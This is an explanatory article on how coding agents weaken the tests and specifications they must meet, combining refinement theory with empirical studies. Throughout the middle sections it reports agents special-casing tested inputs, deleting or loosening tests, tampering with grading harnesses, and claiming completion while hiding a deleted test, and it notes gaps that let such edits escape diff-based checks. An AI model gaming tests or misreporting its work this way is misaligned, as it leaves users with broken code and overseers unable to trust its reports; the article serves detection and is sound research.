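# Detecting when an agent's edits weaken the specification it must meet

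## Specifications, tests and agents that can edit both

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a loop until it judges a programming task done. Programmers use these agents to fix bugs, add features and repair failing tests, and usually take a passing test suite as a sign of success. The agent can normally edit both the program and the tests, so it can get the tests to pass by correcting the program or by making the tests check less. Programming theorists worked out long ago how to determine which of two specifications requires more. Comparing the tests before and after an edit in this way might separate a legitimate update from a lowered requirement.

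### What a specification requires

A specification states what a program must do, which divides all possible programs into those that satisfy it and those that don't. Ernst's *Comparing procedure specifications*, a set of teaching slides from the University of Washington, gives the example "returns an integer ≥ its argument". A program that adds five to the argument satisfies this specification, and so does one that ignores the argument and always returns the largest integer the language can hold. A program that doubles the argument doesn't satisfy it, since doubling −3 gives −6. Ernst concludes that it is meaningless to call a program "correct" without saying which specification it satisfies.

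A precise specification usually has two parts. The precondition is what must be true of the input, and the postcondition is what must be true of the result if the precondition held. Together they form a contract, to which programmers often add invariants, conditions that must hold before and after every operation on some piece of data. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models write postconditions, traces the theory to Hoare in 1969 and the word "contract" to Meyer in 1992. Its example is a function that finds the largest number in a list. The precondition is that the list is not empty, and the postcondition is that the returned value occurs in the list and no element exceeds it. Without the requirement that the value occur in the list, a program could satisfy the postcondition by always returning the largest integer the machine can hold.

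Meyer (1992) explained contracts with the example of a courier service. The customer must provide a package of at most 5 kilograms, with no dimension above 2 metres, and pay 100 francs; the courier must then deliver it within four hours. If the package weighs 6 kilograms, the courier has no obligation to deliver it. MIT's *Specifications* (2017), a course reading on software construction, states the same rule for code as a logical implication: if the precondition holds when the call begins, the postcondition must hold when it ends. If the precondition does not hold, the program may return nonsense, crash or run forever without breaking the contract. A programmer can therefore weaken a specification by promising less in the postcondition or by adding conditions to the precondition.

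### What a test checks

According to the same MIT reading, every programmer has a specification in mind, but not all of them write it down. Far more projects have tests than written specifications. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides a test into four parts: an input, the program under test, the output, and the oracle, which decides whether the test passes. The oracle is usually one or more assertions, lines of code that raise an error unless some condition is true. To test a function that recognises leap years, a programmer might run it on 1900 and assert that the answer is "false". The programmer has to know from somewhere that 1900 was not a leap year, and Mughal and Bilal sort oracles by that source. One of two identical assertions may come from a written rule and the other from a guess, or from whatever the program happened to print.

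A postcondition covers every input that the precondition admits, while a test covers only the inputs its author chose, so a program can pass every test and still get other inputs wrong. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes a task in which a function had to parse text from a string. The human developer wrapped the string so that the existing code could read it like an open file. The agent instead split it into lines, which dropped the characters that end each line. The agent's version failed tests that were hidden from it, and in a later task the agent copied the line-splitting logic into another part of the program.

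A test can also be wrong because it checks more than the specification requires. In an example from MIT's reading, a function must return some position at which a value occurs in a list. If the function searches for 7 in the list 7, 7, 7, a test that accepts only position 0 is wrong, because the specification permits any of the three positions. The right correction is to loosen the assertion so that it accepts all three.

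### A discount function

The function `apply_discount(price, percent)` takes a price and a percentage and returns what the customer pays. Its precondition is that neither number is negative. Its postcondition is that it returns the price less the given percentage if the percentage is from 0 to 100, and raises an error if the percentage is above 100. The error is part of the postcondition because the function must reject such inputs. MIT's *Designing Specifications* (2021) recommends this arrangement for functions that anyone may call, since a caller who breaks a precondition has no predictable way to recover.

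Three tests accompany the function:

| Test | Input | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value | price 200, percentage 10 | the result equals 180 |
| Error | price 200, percentage 120 | the call raises an error |
| Range | every price ≥ 0 with every percentage from 0 to 100 | the result lies between 0 and the price |

The range test reads like a postcondition, and in a proof tool it could be one. In an ordinary test suite, a testing tool runs it on a few hundred generated pairs of numbers.

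### How a coding agent works in a repository

The model in a coding agent produces only text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the user's request to the model, which replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model replies with a final message.

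Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists six steps the agent is likely to take when asked to fix failing tests: run the suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. The agent can access every file in the project directory and run any command that the user could. Test files sit in the same directory as the program, and the harness treats an edit to a test file like any other file edit. Users can have the agent ask before each change, but Anthropic's *Best practices* warns that after the tenth approval people click through without reviewing.

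In UT Austin's lecture slides *Coding agent fundamentals*, a test result such as "2 failed, 14 passed" goes back into the model's context and shapes the next step. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes the simplest arrangement, in which the agent stops when the model judges the task complete. Anthropic recommends a firmer test of completion, a check that returns pass or fail, so that the agent works, runs the check and tries again until the check passes. Users can also install a script that prevents the agent from finishing while the check fails, although Claude Code overrides the script after it has blocked the agent eight times in a row.

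Running the tests and fixing what fails is sensible engineering, but it makes agents depend on failures to find problems. In *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven agent configurations 314 real code changes from Java projects and asked them to find and update the affected tests. The agents mostly ran the tests and fixed what failed. They did worst on tests that still passed but no longer checked the new behaviour properly, because no failure prompted them to look. On these tests, their average F1 score, which penalises both missed tests and false alarms, was about 36%.

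### When a test fails

A failing test shows that the program and the oracle disagree, but not which of them is at fault. According to Ernst's slides, the program, the specification or both may be wrong, but it is usually better to change the program.

A failing test usually means the program is wrong, but sometimes the test is out of date. One of the changes that Shang and colleagues collected altered how jsoup, a Java library for reading web pages, indents its output. Several tests failed because they compared that output with text in the old layout, so the developers updated the tests. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes a similar problem with an agent that repaired test failures at Meta. Engineers often objected that it changed the program or reverted a colleague's work when it should have changed the test. Meta's team then added a setting that let the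 agent edit some test files. Banning all test edits would have preserved the behaviour those engineers disliked.

Coding agents routinely edit tests. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,259 fixes by coding agents for slow code and found that 37% changed at least one test file. Of the test files those fixes touched, 69% were existing files that the agents modified. Few of these edits need raise suspicion, because most of the fixes that changed test files added new test cases and only three removed any.

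An agent can also change the requirement itself when the requirement is in a file or in the program's public interface. In *Respect the Spec*, the programmer ezyang describes asking a model to add type declarations to code in which a public function returned a dictionary with the key `pass`. Its chosen syntax did not allow that word, so the model renamed the key to `pass_`, which would have broken any other program that looked up the old key. In another case, the model could not fix a failing test, so it replaced the test's contents with `assert True`, which passes whatever the program does.

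### Three edits, one result

Suppose that `apply_discount` has a bug:

```python
def apply_discount(price, percent):
    if percent > 100:
        raise ValueError("percentage above 100")
    return price * percent / 100
```

The last line returns the amount of the discount instead of the discounted price. For a price of 200 and a percentage of 10, it returns 20, so the exact-value test fails. The other two tests pass because the function still raises its error and the discount, like the discounted price, always lies between 0 and the original price.

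A repair changes the last line to `return price - price * percent / 100`. The function now returns 180, and the tests are unchanged.

For an example of an update, suppose the shop decides that no discount may exceed 15, and a programmer adds the cap to the repaired program. The function now returns 185 for the same input, and the exact-value test fails again because it still checks for the result under the old policy. The agent changes "equals 180" to "equals 185".

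A weakening is an edit after which the tests accept every program they accepted before, and also some that they used to reject. In this example, the agent leaves the bug in place and edits the exact-value test from "equals 180" to "is not None", which in Python checks only that the function returned a value. The function still returns 20, so the test passes and the shop sells a 200-franc coat for 20 francs instead of 180.

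| Edit | File changed | Result for (200, 10) | Correct result | Test run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | program | 180 | 180 | 3 passed |
| Update | test | 185 | 185 | 3 passed |
| Weakening | test | 20 | 180 | 3 passed |

A reviewer who sees only the last column cannot tell the three cases apart, because the test runner reports only the number and names of the passing tests, which are the same in each. If the agent had deleted the test, the count would have dropped to two. Line coverage, a common measure of how much of a program the tests execute, doesn't reveal the change either, since the weakened test still calls the function with the same input and runs the same lines.

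*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) defines a false positive as a test that fails on a version of the program where it ought to pass, and a false negative as one that passes where it ought to fail. In these terms, the update removed a false positive, while the weakening turned a test that had correctly caught a bug into a false negative. Someone still has to know how the test *ought* to turn out. The paper deliberately leaves this open, noting that one engineer's expectation may differ from another's.

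In practice, agents sometimes propose subtler edits than "is not None". Google's FlowAgent suggests repairs when a programmer's change breaks tests. According to *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026), its instructions to the model list updating the tests' expected values as one possible repair, and it shows developers a suggestion only after confirming a passing run. Even so, some of the suggestions developers saw told the test runner to skip the failing test or wrapped the assertion in code that suppressed the failure. In another case, a test expected a count of 2 and the correct new value was 3. FlowAgent proposed "greater than 2", which would also pass if the program sent 400 messages.

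Developers saw those suggestions as a diff, a listing of the changed lines, and did not apply them. UT Austin's slides likewise recommend inspecting the diff together with the test output before accepting an agent's work. For `apply_discount`, a reviewer would see the weakening immediately in the diff. The update would be harder to judge, because a reviewer who didn't know about the cap on discounts would see only that the agent had changed an expected value to match the program's output. A person also has to read every such diff, even if bad ones are rare.

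The two test edits differ, though, in a way that does not depend on the shop's policy. "Is not None" accepts every program that "equals 180" accepted and many more, while "equals 185" rejects all of those programs and accepts a different set. A tool could in principle work this out from the old and new versions of the test alone. Can a formal ordering of specifications by strength therefore distinguish the repair, the update and the weakening?

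## How agents weaken tests, and how often

The usefulness of such a comparison would depend on how often agents weaken tests and how they do it. Researchers have studied this in tasks that an honest agent must fail, records of real working sessions, and code that projects have already accepted. The published rates range from below 1% to above 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each team counted, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing the study's design.

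### Tasks that an honest agent must fail

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses tests that contradict the written task, which removes the ambiguity of a passing run. Applied to `apply_discount`, the method would change "equals 180" to "equals 181" and leave the function's description unchanged. A correct program would then fail, so if the run passes, the agent has either written a program that violates the description or interfered with the test.

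The benchmark has two versions of each task. The one-off version has a single wrong expected value, as in this example. The conflicting version keeps the correct assertion and adds a wrong one for the same input, so the function would have to return both 180 and 181. Zhong and colleagues had a language model write these changes for problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming exercises, and SWE-bench, a set of real issues from open-source repositories. For SWE-bench, they ran each altered test on the developers' fix and on the unrepaired code, and dropped the task if either passed. The agents could read and write the test files but had instructions not to modify the tests. They had up to ten attempts, with feedback on failures.

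GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, its rate fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test instead of working around it. The same change lowered the rate for OpenAI's o3 from above 85% to 33%. Prompt wording had a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. All of these models are from 2025, and their rates are now out of date.

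The benchmark sorts the violations into four categories:

- modifying test cases;
- overloading comparison operators, so that a wrong result still counts as equal to the expected one;
- recording extra state, so that identical calls return different results;
- special-casing, where the program returns what the test wants for the tested input and behaves differently elsewhere.

Only modified test cases can show up as a weaker specification. An agent that special-cases `apply_discount` leaves the "equals 181" test in place and adds a branch to the code for a price of 200 and a percentage of 10. The test file doesn't change, so a tool that compares its two versions finds nothing. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder modified tests in more than 79% of their violations, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods more than 14% of the time. Making the tests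 read-only therefore helped most with Opus 4.1, but it did not prevent special-casing. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated violations, but the agents then solved fewer of the unaltered tasks.

The benchmark also counts any pass that follows a test edit as a violation. An agent that changed 181 back to 180 would be in violation because its instructions forbade the edit, even though making that change would be right in an ordinary repository.

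### Newer models and a record they cannot edit

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three newer Claude models on the LiveCodeBench tasks. Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 90 one-off tasks (43%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 90 and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 60. None passed a conflicting task. Across both versions, the rates were 21.7%, 2.8% and 1.7%. Haiku solved 57 of 60 unaltered tasks, so its low rate does not come from an inability to program.

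In all 55 violations that Ghosh examined closely, the agent had written a special case into the program and left no edited test behind. The agents did this early rather than after a long run of failures. Half had written the special case by their fourth turn, and 16 included it in their first version, before running any test.

Adding one sentence to the prompt removed most of Sonnet's violations. On the same 60 one-off tasks, its count fell from 22 to 8 with a sentence about an AI reviewer, to 6 with "This session is recorded", and to 1 with an instruction not to special-case tests. Its success on unaltered tasks barely changed. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the agents named the special case in all 55 violations, but without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of 52.

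Each agent ran in a sealed container, and a program outside the container signed a log of every tool call. Ghosh compared two ways of finding the 55 violations. Fixed rules applied to the signed log caught 27. The rules checked for changed test files, network attempts and values copied from the tests into the program, so they missed special cases that did not repeat those values. A language model judging the same log caught all 55. It also caught all 55 from the agent's final report alone, but that works only as long as agents disclose what they did.

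In three runs, Sonnet replaced the impossible assertion with a statement that does nothing, ran the tests, and restored the assertion in its next call. The record shows these edits, but a check that compares only the first and last versions of the test file would find no change in any of the three runs. Programmers also do this to find out whether everything else passes, so the edit alone doesn't prove bad intent, though one of the three runs did end in a violation.

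Ghosh's pilot with Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model, shows the opposite error. Each task had a pair of tests that contradicted each other, and in the first 12 runs the prompt did not forbid test edits. In nine of those runs, the agent edited the contradictory test and declared the task done. A rule based only on actions labelled all nine as false claims of success, but the agent had disclosed the edit in every report, sometimes as a typo fix. When a later prompt forbade test edits and asked the model to say so if the tests could not all pass, it reported the failure in all 12 runs.

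Developers run similar trials before releasing a model and publish the results in a system card. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when the prompt discouraged it. The figures for the earlier Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. These rates cover every method of cheating, not only edits to tests. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* instead reports how often a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. An agent can weaken a test without going beyond its permitted target, so GPT-6 Astra may still weaken tests.

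### Solvable tasks with an automatic grader

Agents also tamper with tests on tasks they could solve honestly. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), from the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, describes an automated review of their agent's runs on training tasks. The review found "test-oracle tampering" in 3.69% of runs and "evaluation-harness tampering", which targets the system that runs and grades the tests, in 8.25%. "Visible-test overfitting" was more common, at 30%.

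The agent solved 60% of the tasks overall, but only 47% in the runs where it tampered with an oracle. This correlation does not show whether the tampering failed or the agent tampered mostly on tasks that were already going badly.

Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, show how much the reported rate depends on what is counted. They trained a small coding agent at Microsoft Research and searched its runs for suspicious patterns, such as editing test files or looking through the project's version history. The search flagged 21.3% of the runs. Three language models then judged the flagged runs by majority vote and confirmed an attempt to cheat in 2.5%. Most of the confirmed attempts were classed as "Weaken graded test". None succeeded, because the grader restored the original tests before running them. By the judges' count, treating every edited test file as tampering would have produced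 a rate several times too high.

### Real working sessions

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for their own work. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study. A language model checked each transcript against a written rubric for two behaviours. "Overselling" means presenting the agent's work as more complete or better checked than it is. "Monitor evasion" means weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission. The model marked a case as severe if the behaviour was blatant and persistent, or had serious consequences.

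In one of the severe cases, a user had asked the agent to update integration tests after removing a feature. One test kept failing, so the agent deleted it. The agent noted the deletion in its reasoning, but in its summary for the user it put a tick beside "Integration Tests Converted" and gave the number of tests converted in that file without mentioning the deleted one. Other agents reasoned that they should not disable tests but then did so.

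The headline rate of about 2% of sessions for each behaviour comes from the public collection alone, where 1.8% of sessions contained severe overselling and 1.9% contained severe monitor evasion. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.1% and 0.0%. Across both sets, roughly 1% of sessions contained severe overselling. These rates don't measure how often agents weaken tests. An agent can delete a test and say so, which isn't overselling, or exaggerate what it has finished without changing any tests. The deleted integration test shows that test weakening and overselling sometimes occur together, but the study doesn't report how often.

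### Merged pull requests

A pull request is a proposed set of changes that other developers review before merging it into a project. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, collected 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java repositories, covering January 2025 to April 2026. They found traces of a coding agent, such as a bot account or a co-author line, in 18,375 of them. They treated the other 95,759 as human work, though some may contain agent code that left no trace.

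Compared with people working in the same repository on changes of the same size, agents added tests more often and modified or deleted them less often. When agents modified a test, they added at least one assertion in 23.5% of cases, against 19.6% for people. The two groups removed or rewrote assertions about equally often, at 14%.

This study's closest measure of weakened tests is the number of modified test methods that lost their last explicit assertion. Such a test still runs the program but fails only if the program crashes. Agent-supported pull requests did this to 458 of the test methods they modified (0.79%), and people did it to 1,658 of theirs (0.49%). The agent rate is about 1.6 times the human rate, but this may not mean that agents are that much more likely to remove oracles.

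Milanese and colleagues do not conclude from the raw percentages that agents lose the oracle more often than people, because a few projects account for most of the losses. Their statistical model lets both the baseline and the difference between agents and people vary by repository. For a typical repository, it estimates that agents lose the oracle far less often than people do. Agents lose it more often in an estimated 22% of repositories, and the difference is statistically significant in seven repositories. Pooling the projects also hides a difference in how often test code changes. Agents and people seem to change test code equally often across all projects combined, but within a given project agents do so noticeably more often. The pooled figures hide this because agents work mostly in projects that test less.

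The measure can also overcount or undercount weakened tests. If a programmer moves the assertions of several tests into a shared helper function, the measure counts each test as having lost its explicit oracle, even though it still checks what it did before. But the edit from "equals 180" to "is not None" leaves the test with one assertion, so the measure doesn't count it as a lost oracle, even though the test is weaker. Milanese and colleagues therefore write that their data don't show whether agents weaken tests more often than developers.

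Deleted tests are also hard to interpret. Milanese and colleagues cite a study of six Java programs, done before coding agents existed. It found that people deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them, usually because the code under test no longer existed.

### What a diff leaves out

A much more alarming number comes from Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*. They classified 86,156 changes to test files, one for each file in each pull request, from 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents. They found weak oracle signals, or none at all, in 80.2% of them. Their scheme has eight categories:

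| Tier | What the added lines contain |
|---|---|
| Weak | no assertion |
| Weak | only checks that something exists or is not null |
| Weak | only true-or-false assertions that compare no value |
| Weak | only checks that the program made certain calls |
| Weak | only a match with a stored copy of earlier output |
| Strong | a comparison with a value |
| Strong | a check of an error, a type or the contents of a collection |
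| Strong | two or more different kinds of strong check |

The classifier searched only the lines that each pull request added. If an agent corrects an import at the top of a file with fifty exact-value tests, the added line has no assertion, so the change counts as weak even though all fifty tests still work. A change that only deletes one of the fifty tests also counts as weak. A high share of weak patches can therefore occur even when test suites remain as strict as before.

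For the same reason, the labels do not show whether a change weakens the tests. If an agent adds a new test that asserts only "is not None", the classifier labels the change weak, even though the suite checks no less than before. If an agent replaces "equals 180" with "equals 20" to match the buggy version of `apply_discount`, the classifier labels the change strong because the assertion still compares the result with a value.

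Banik and colleagues recognise the problem with partial files and report newly created files separately, because the added lines in a new file are the whole file. Strong oracles appear in 67% of Claude Code's new test files but only 18% of those from OpenAI's Codex, which supplied 65% of the pull requests. The missing context therefore explains only part of the 80.2%. The data end in July 2025, so they describe agents that are now well over a year old.

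Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Test Presence*, used the same collection of pull requests but got a very different result. They retrieved the complete Python test files, classified each assertion, and found that 85.37% of the assertions in the agents' files were strong, against 88.1% in the human files. Part of the difference arises because Banik and colleagues rated patches rather than assertions. They count a file without any assertion as a weak patch, but such a file doesn't affect a percentage of assertions. Complete files may also contain assertions that people wrote before the agent edited them. The two studies also define strength differently. Jhanglani and colleagues count an assertion that `is_valid(x)` is true as strong, whereas Banik and colleagues put true-or-false checks without a compared value in the weak tier.

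Milanese and colleagues found no explicit oracle in 6.4% of the test methods that agents added and 10.6% of those that humans added. Some of that gap may arise because people more often put assertions in helper functions.

### Valid tests lost without a motive

Requirements can also disappear when no one stands to gain from it. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) had eight language models write test suites for short Java and Python programs. They kept only the programs that passed every generated test, with about 13 tests per program. They then changed each program slightly and had the same model write a suite for the new version in a fresh session.

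Some of the changes altered the program's behaviour, for instance by ending a loop one step early. After such a change, the new suite lacked an average of 8.8 tests from the old one. Other changes, such as renaming a variable or adding an empty `else` branch, did not affect behaviour. Every old test remained valid after these, yet the new suite lacked an average of 10.9 of them. The share of the program's branches that the tests exercised fell from 76% to 69%.

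The models generated new tests for what looked like a different program, without access to the old suite, so the tests that Haroon and colleagues call "discarded" were not deliberately dropped. The numbers can also miss weakened tests, because two tests counted as the same if they executed the same lines, even if the regenerated test had a looser assertion.

The models had no reason to cheat, and their failing tests suggest that they didn't. After a program's behaviour was changed, about a fifth of the new tests written for it failed. Over 99% of those failing tests passed on the original version, which the model had not seen in that session. A model cheating to make its tests pass would have copied the program's current output into the assertions. These models apparently based their assertions on what programs of that kind usually do.

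A team that lets an agent replace its old test suite with a regenerated one can lose most of its old tests in a single commit. The remaining tests may all pass, and a search of the transcripts for bad intent would find nothing suspicious. Comparing the old and new suites could, in principle, reveal the missing requirements.

### Why the rates differ

| Study | Unit | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
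| *ImpossibleBench* | impossible task | any pass | 1% to 92% for GPT-5 |
| Ghosh | impossible task | any pass | 1.7% to 21.7% |
| Kim and colleagues | benchmark run | attempt confirmed by judges | 2.5% |
| Zhang | public working session | severe overselling | 1.8% |
| Milanese and colleagues | modified test method | last explicit assertion gone | 0.79% |
| Banik and colleagues | changed test file | no strong check in added lines | 80.2% |

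The violation rates on impossible tasks apply only when an agent cannot make the tests pass without a violation, and most working sessions never reach that point. Suppose one task in fifty contains a test that no correct program can pass, and an agent commits a violation on 43% of those tasks, as Sonnet 5.5 did on the one-off tasks. Violations would then occur in fewer than 1% of all tasks, so an agent with a high rate in the laboratory can still have a low rate in practice.

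Reviewers also reject some bad edits, as the developers at Google did when FlowAgent suggested skipping a failing test, so those edits never enter a data set of merged changes. The 0.79% figure covers only merged changes and doesn't measure how many weakened tests agents proposed or how much time reviewers spent catching them.

None of these teams measured weakening directly, which would require comparing what each edited test accepted before and after the edit. They instead counted passes that should have been impossible, misleading reports, missing assertions and lines in a diff.

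## Refinement: when one specification is at least as strong as another

Programming theorists compare specifications using a relation called refinement. A new specification refines an old one if the old one accepts every program the new one accepts. "Refines" therefore means "is at least as strong as", and two specifications that accept the same programs refine each other.

Checking the relation in both directions gives four possible outcomes:

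| New refines old | Old refines new | The edit is |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | equivalent |
| yes | no | a strengthening |
| no | yes | a weakening |
| no | no | incomparable |

Refinement is transitive, so if the third version of a contract refines the second and the second refines the first, the third refines the first. In *On the Refinement Calculus*, Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner (1988) also prove that replacing part of a program with a refinement of that part refines the whole program. Code that relied on a function's old contract can therefore rely on a stronger one without changes.

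### A rule for contracts

Nobody can list all the programs that a specification accepts, so a practical check has to work from the text of the two contracts. Let the old contract have precondition P and postcondition Q, and the new one P′ and Q′. A program satisfies a contract if, for every input that meets the precondition, it terminates with a result that meets the postcondition. The new contract refines the old one if two conditions hold, where ⇒ means "implies" and ∧ means "and":

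- coverage: P ⇒ P′, for every input;
- results: (P ∧ Q′) ⇒ Q, for every input and every result.

The new contract must cover every input that the old one covered. On those inputs, it may allow only results that the old contract allowed.

The proof starts with any program that satisfies the new contract and any input that meets P. By the coverage condition, the input also meets P′, so the program terminates with a result that meets Q′. By the results condition, that result also meets Q. This holds for every input that meets P, so the program satisfies the old contract.

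Conversely, if the new contract refines the old one, both conditions hold. This assumes that at least one program satisfies the new contract and that a program that runs forever on a covered input violates its contract.

If the coverage condition fails, some input meets P but not P′. A program that runs forever on that input and behaves like M on all others still satisfies the new contract, which doesn't cover the input, but it violates the old one. The new contract therefore doesn't refine the old one.

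If the results condition fails, then for some input that meets P, Q′ allows a result that Q forbids. If we change M to return that result for that input, the changed program again satisfies the new contract and violates the old one.

Both arguments start from M, so they don't apply to a new contract that no program can satisfy. The coverage argument also depends on counting termination as part of correctness. Suppose the old contract covers every input and allows any result, while no input meets the new contract's precondition. If termination did not count, every program would satisfy both contracts and they would refine each other, although P ⇒ P′ is false. If termination counts, only the old contract requires the program to finish.

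### Adding a precondition weakens the contract

Fewer inputs meet a stronger precondition, so the program must give a correct result on fewer inputs and the contract is weaker. People often get this coverage condition backwards, expecting a stronger precondition to strengthen the contract.

The buggy version of `apply_discount` returns the discount instead of the discounted price, and the two are equal when the percentage is 50. If an agent added the precondition `percent == 50` without changing the code or the postcondition, the buggy function would satisfy its contract. A reviewer looking for deleted or loosened requirements would find none, because the edit only adds a line.

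In *Programming from Specifications*, Morgan explains the direction of refinement through a negotiation between a client and a programmer. The client wants the program to work in more situations, while the programmer wants to know more about the situations in which it will run. Refinement means improvement from the client's point of view. In one of Morgan's informal examples, a product that needs less memory refines one that needs more.

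### Four edits to the discount function

The contract of `apply_discount` from the first section can be written as follows, if an error counts as a kind of result:

- P: price ≥ 0 and percent ≥ 0;
- Q: if percent ≤ 100, the result equals price − price × percent / 100; if percent > 100, the result is an error.

A programmer makes an equivalent edit by rewriting the formula as price × (100 − percent) / 100. In exact arithmetic, the required number stays the same, so both conditions hold in both directions. On a real machine, the two formulas can round differently, and a strict comparison would then find a difference in the last decimal place.

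The programmer strengthens the contract by removing "percent ≥ 0" from the precondition and requiring an error for negative percentages. The new contract covers every input that the old one covered and requires the same results for those inputs. The reverse check fails because the old contract does not cover a percentage of −10. For a price of 200 and a percentage of −10, the repaired function from the first section returns 220, which the old contract permitted but the new one forbids.

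An agent weakens the specification if it adds "percent ≤ 100" to the precondition, though the edit might look like a sensible clarification because nobody should ask for a 120% discount. P ⇒ P′ fails for a percentage of 120, and the function no longer has to raise an error for that input. A function without the error check now satisfies the contract. For a price of 200 and a 120% discount, it returns −40, so the shop would owe the customer 40 francs.

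The cap on discounts is an incomparable edit. For a price of 200 and a percentage of 10, the old contract requires a result of 180 and the new one requires 185, so the results condition fails in both directions and no program satisfies both contracts.

| Edit | P ⇒ P′ | (P ∧ Q′) ⇒ Q | Reverse check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the formula | holds | holds | passes | equivalent |
| Require an error for negative percentages | holds | holds | fails | strengthening |
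| Add "percent ≤ 100" to the precondition | fails | holds | passes | weakening |
| Cap the discount at 15 francs | holds | fails | fails | incomparable |

One edit can also strengthen one part of a contract and weaken another. Suppose an agent adds a requirement that negative percentages produce an error and loosens the formula to "the result lies between 0 and the price". The new contract covers more inputs but allows wrong prices, so the edit is incomparable. An agent could disguise almost any weakening by adding a new requirement elsewhere in the contract. A tool that blocked only edits with the outcome "weakening" would let such edits through.

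### Why the results condition contains P

The new postcondition Q′ must imply the old postcondition Q only for inputs that the old contract covers. For example, a square-root function's old contract covers inputs x ≥ 0 and requires a result r with r ≥ 0 and r² = x. A programmer extends the contract to all real numbers, with the same results for x ≥ 0 and a result of 0 for negative inputs. Every program that satisfies the new contract also satisfies the old one, so the edit is a strengthening. Requiring Q′ ⇒ Q for all inputs would wrongly reject this edit, because r = 0 does not satisfy r² = x when x is negative.

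For x = −4, however, Q′ requires r = 0 while Q requires r² = −4, so the simplified condition fails on an input for which the old contract required nothing. Including P limits the check to x ≥ 0, where the two postconditions agree. The check on the edit that added an error for negative percentages needs P for the same reason.

The University of Southampton's *Refinement Laws* include P in their rule for strengthening a postcondition. Morgan's textbook begins with a simplified version without P. A tool that relied on the simplified version would never accept a weakening, but it would raise false alarms whenever a programmer extended a function to new inputs.

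If a program overwrites its inputs, P must refer to their original values. For example, if a version of `apply_discount` stores the discounted price in `price`, then "price ≥ 0" must refer to the price at the start of the call. Morgan and colleagues mark initial values with a subscript 0 to distinguish them from final ones.

Their contracts have a third part, a list of the variables the program may change. Removing a variable from this list strengthens the contract and adding one weakens it, even if P and Q stay the same. The Java Modeling Language (JML), in which programmers write contracts as comments in Java code, has an `assignable` clause for the same purpose. A tool that compared only preconditions and postconditions would miss an edit that allowed `apply_discount` to overwrite the shop's price list.

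### Contracts that demand nothing or too much

A vacuous contract requires nothing of the program. Its precondition may be impossible to meet, such as "percent < 0 and percent > 100". Morgan calls the extreme case "abort", which every program satisfies, including one that runs forever. A postcondition that is always true is almost as weak, because the program only has to terminate. In JML, an agent can produce one by deleting the line that states the postcondition. Leavens and Naumann explain in *An Illustrated Guide to the Model Theory of Supertype Abstraction* that a method without a stated postcondition gets the default `ensures true`, which places no obligation on the implementation.

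The refinement rule catches an edit that makes a useful contract vacuous. If the old precondition admits at least one input and the new one admits none, P ⇒ P′ fails. But every contract refines a vacuous one, so the check accepts any edit if the old contract was already vacuous.

Contracts that no program can satisfy cause the opposite problem. Morgan creates one by removing the precondition from the square-root contract while keeping the requirement r² = x. Both conditions of the rule hold, because the new contract covers more inputs and requires the same results, but no program can satisfy it because −4 has no real square root. The extreme case, which Morgan calls "magic", covers every input and has the postcondition "false". It passes the rule whatever the old contract was, because a false statement implies everything.

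If refinement is defined by which programs a contract accepts, an unimplementable contract refines every other contract, because it accepts no programs and the empty set is a subset of every set. A naive check would therefore approve an edit that kept "equals 180" and added "equals 181" for the same input, as in the conflicting tasks of *ImpossibleBench*. Combining two contracts can also produce an unimplementable one by accident. The slides *Support for Supertype Abstraction in JML* point out that a subclass that inherits its parent's contract and adds its own always refines the parent, but that some of the combined contracts are unsatisfiable.

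The remedy is to test feasibility separately, by checking that every input that meets P′ has at least one result that meets Q′. The extended square root fails this test at every negative number. Passing the test doesn't guarantee that a program exists, because every input may have a suitable result without any single program being able to compute them all.

Morgan and colleagues deliberately leave the feasibility test out of their individual refinement steps. If a programmer makes a contract impossible to meet, no code can satisfy it, so the programmer loses time but never ends up with wrong code. This reasoning assumes that someone eventually checks a program against the contract. A tool that reviews only the edit to the contract must also test feasibility.

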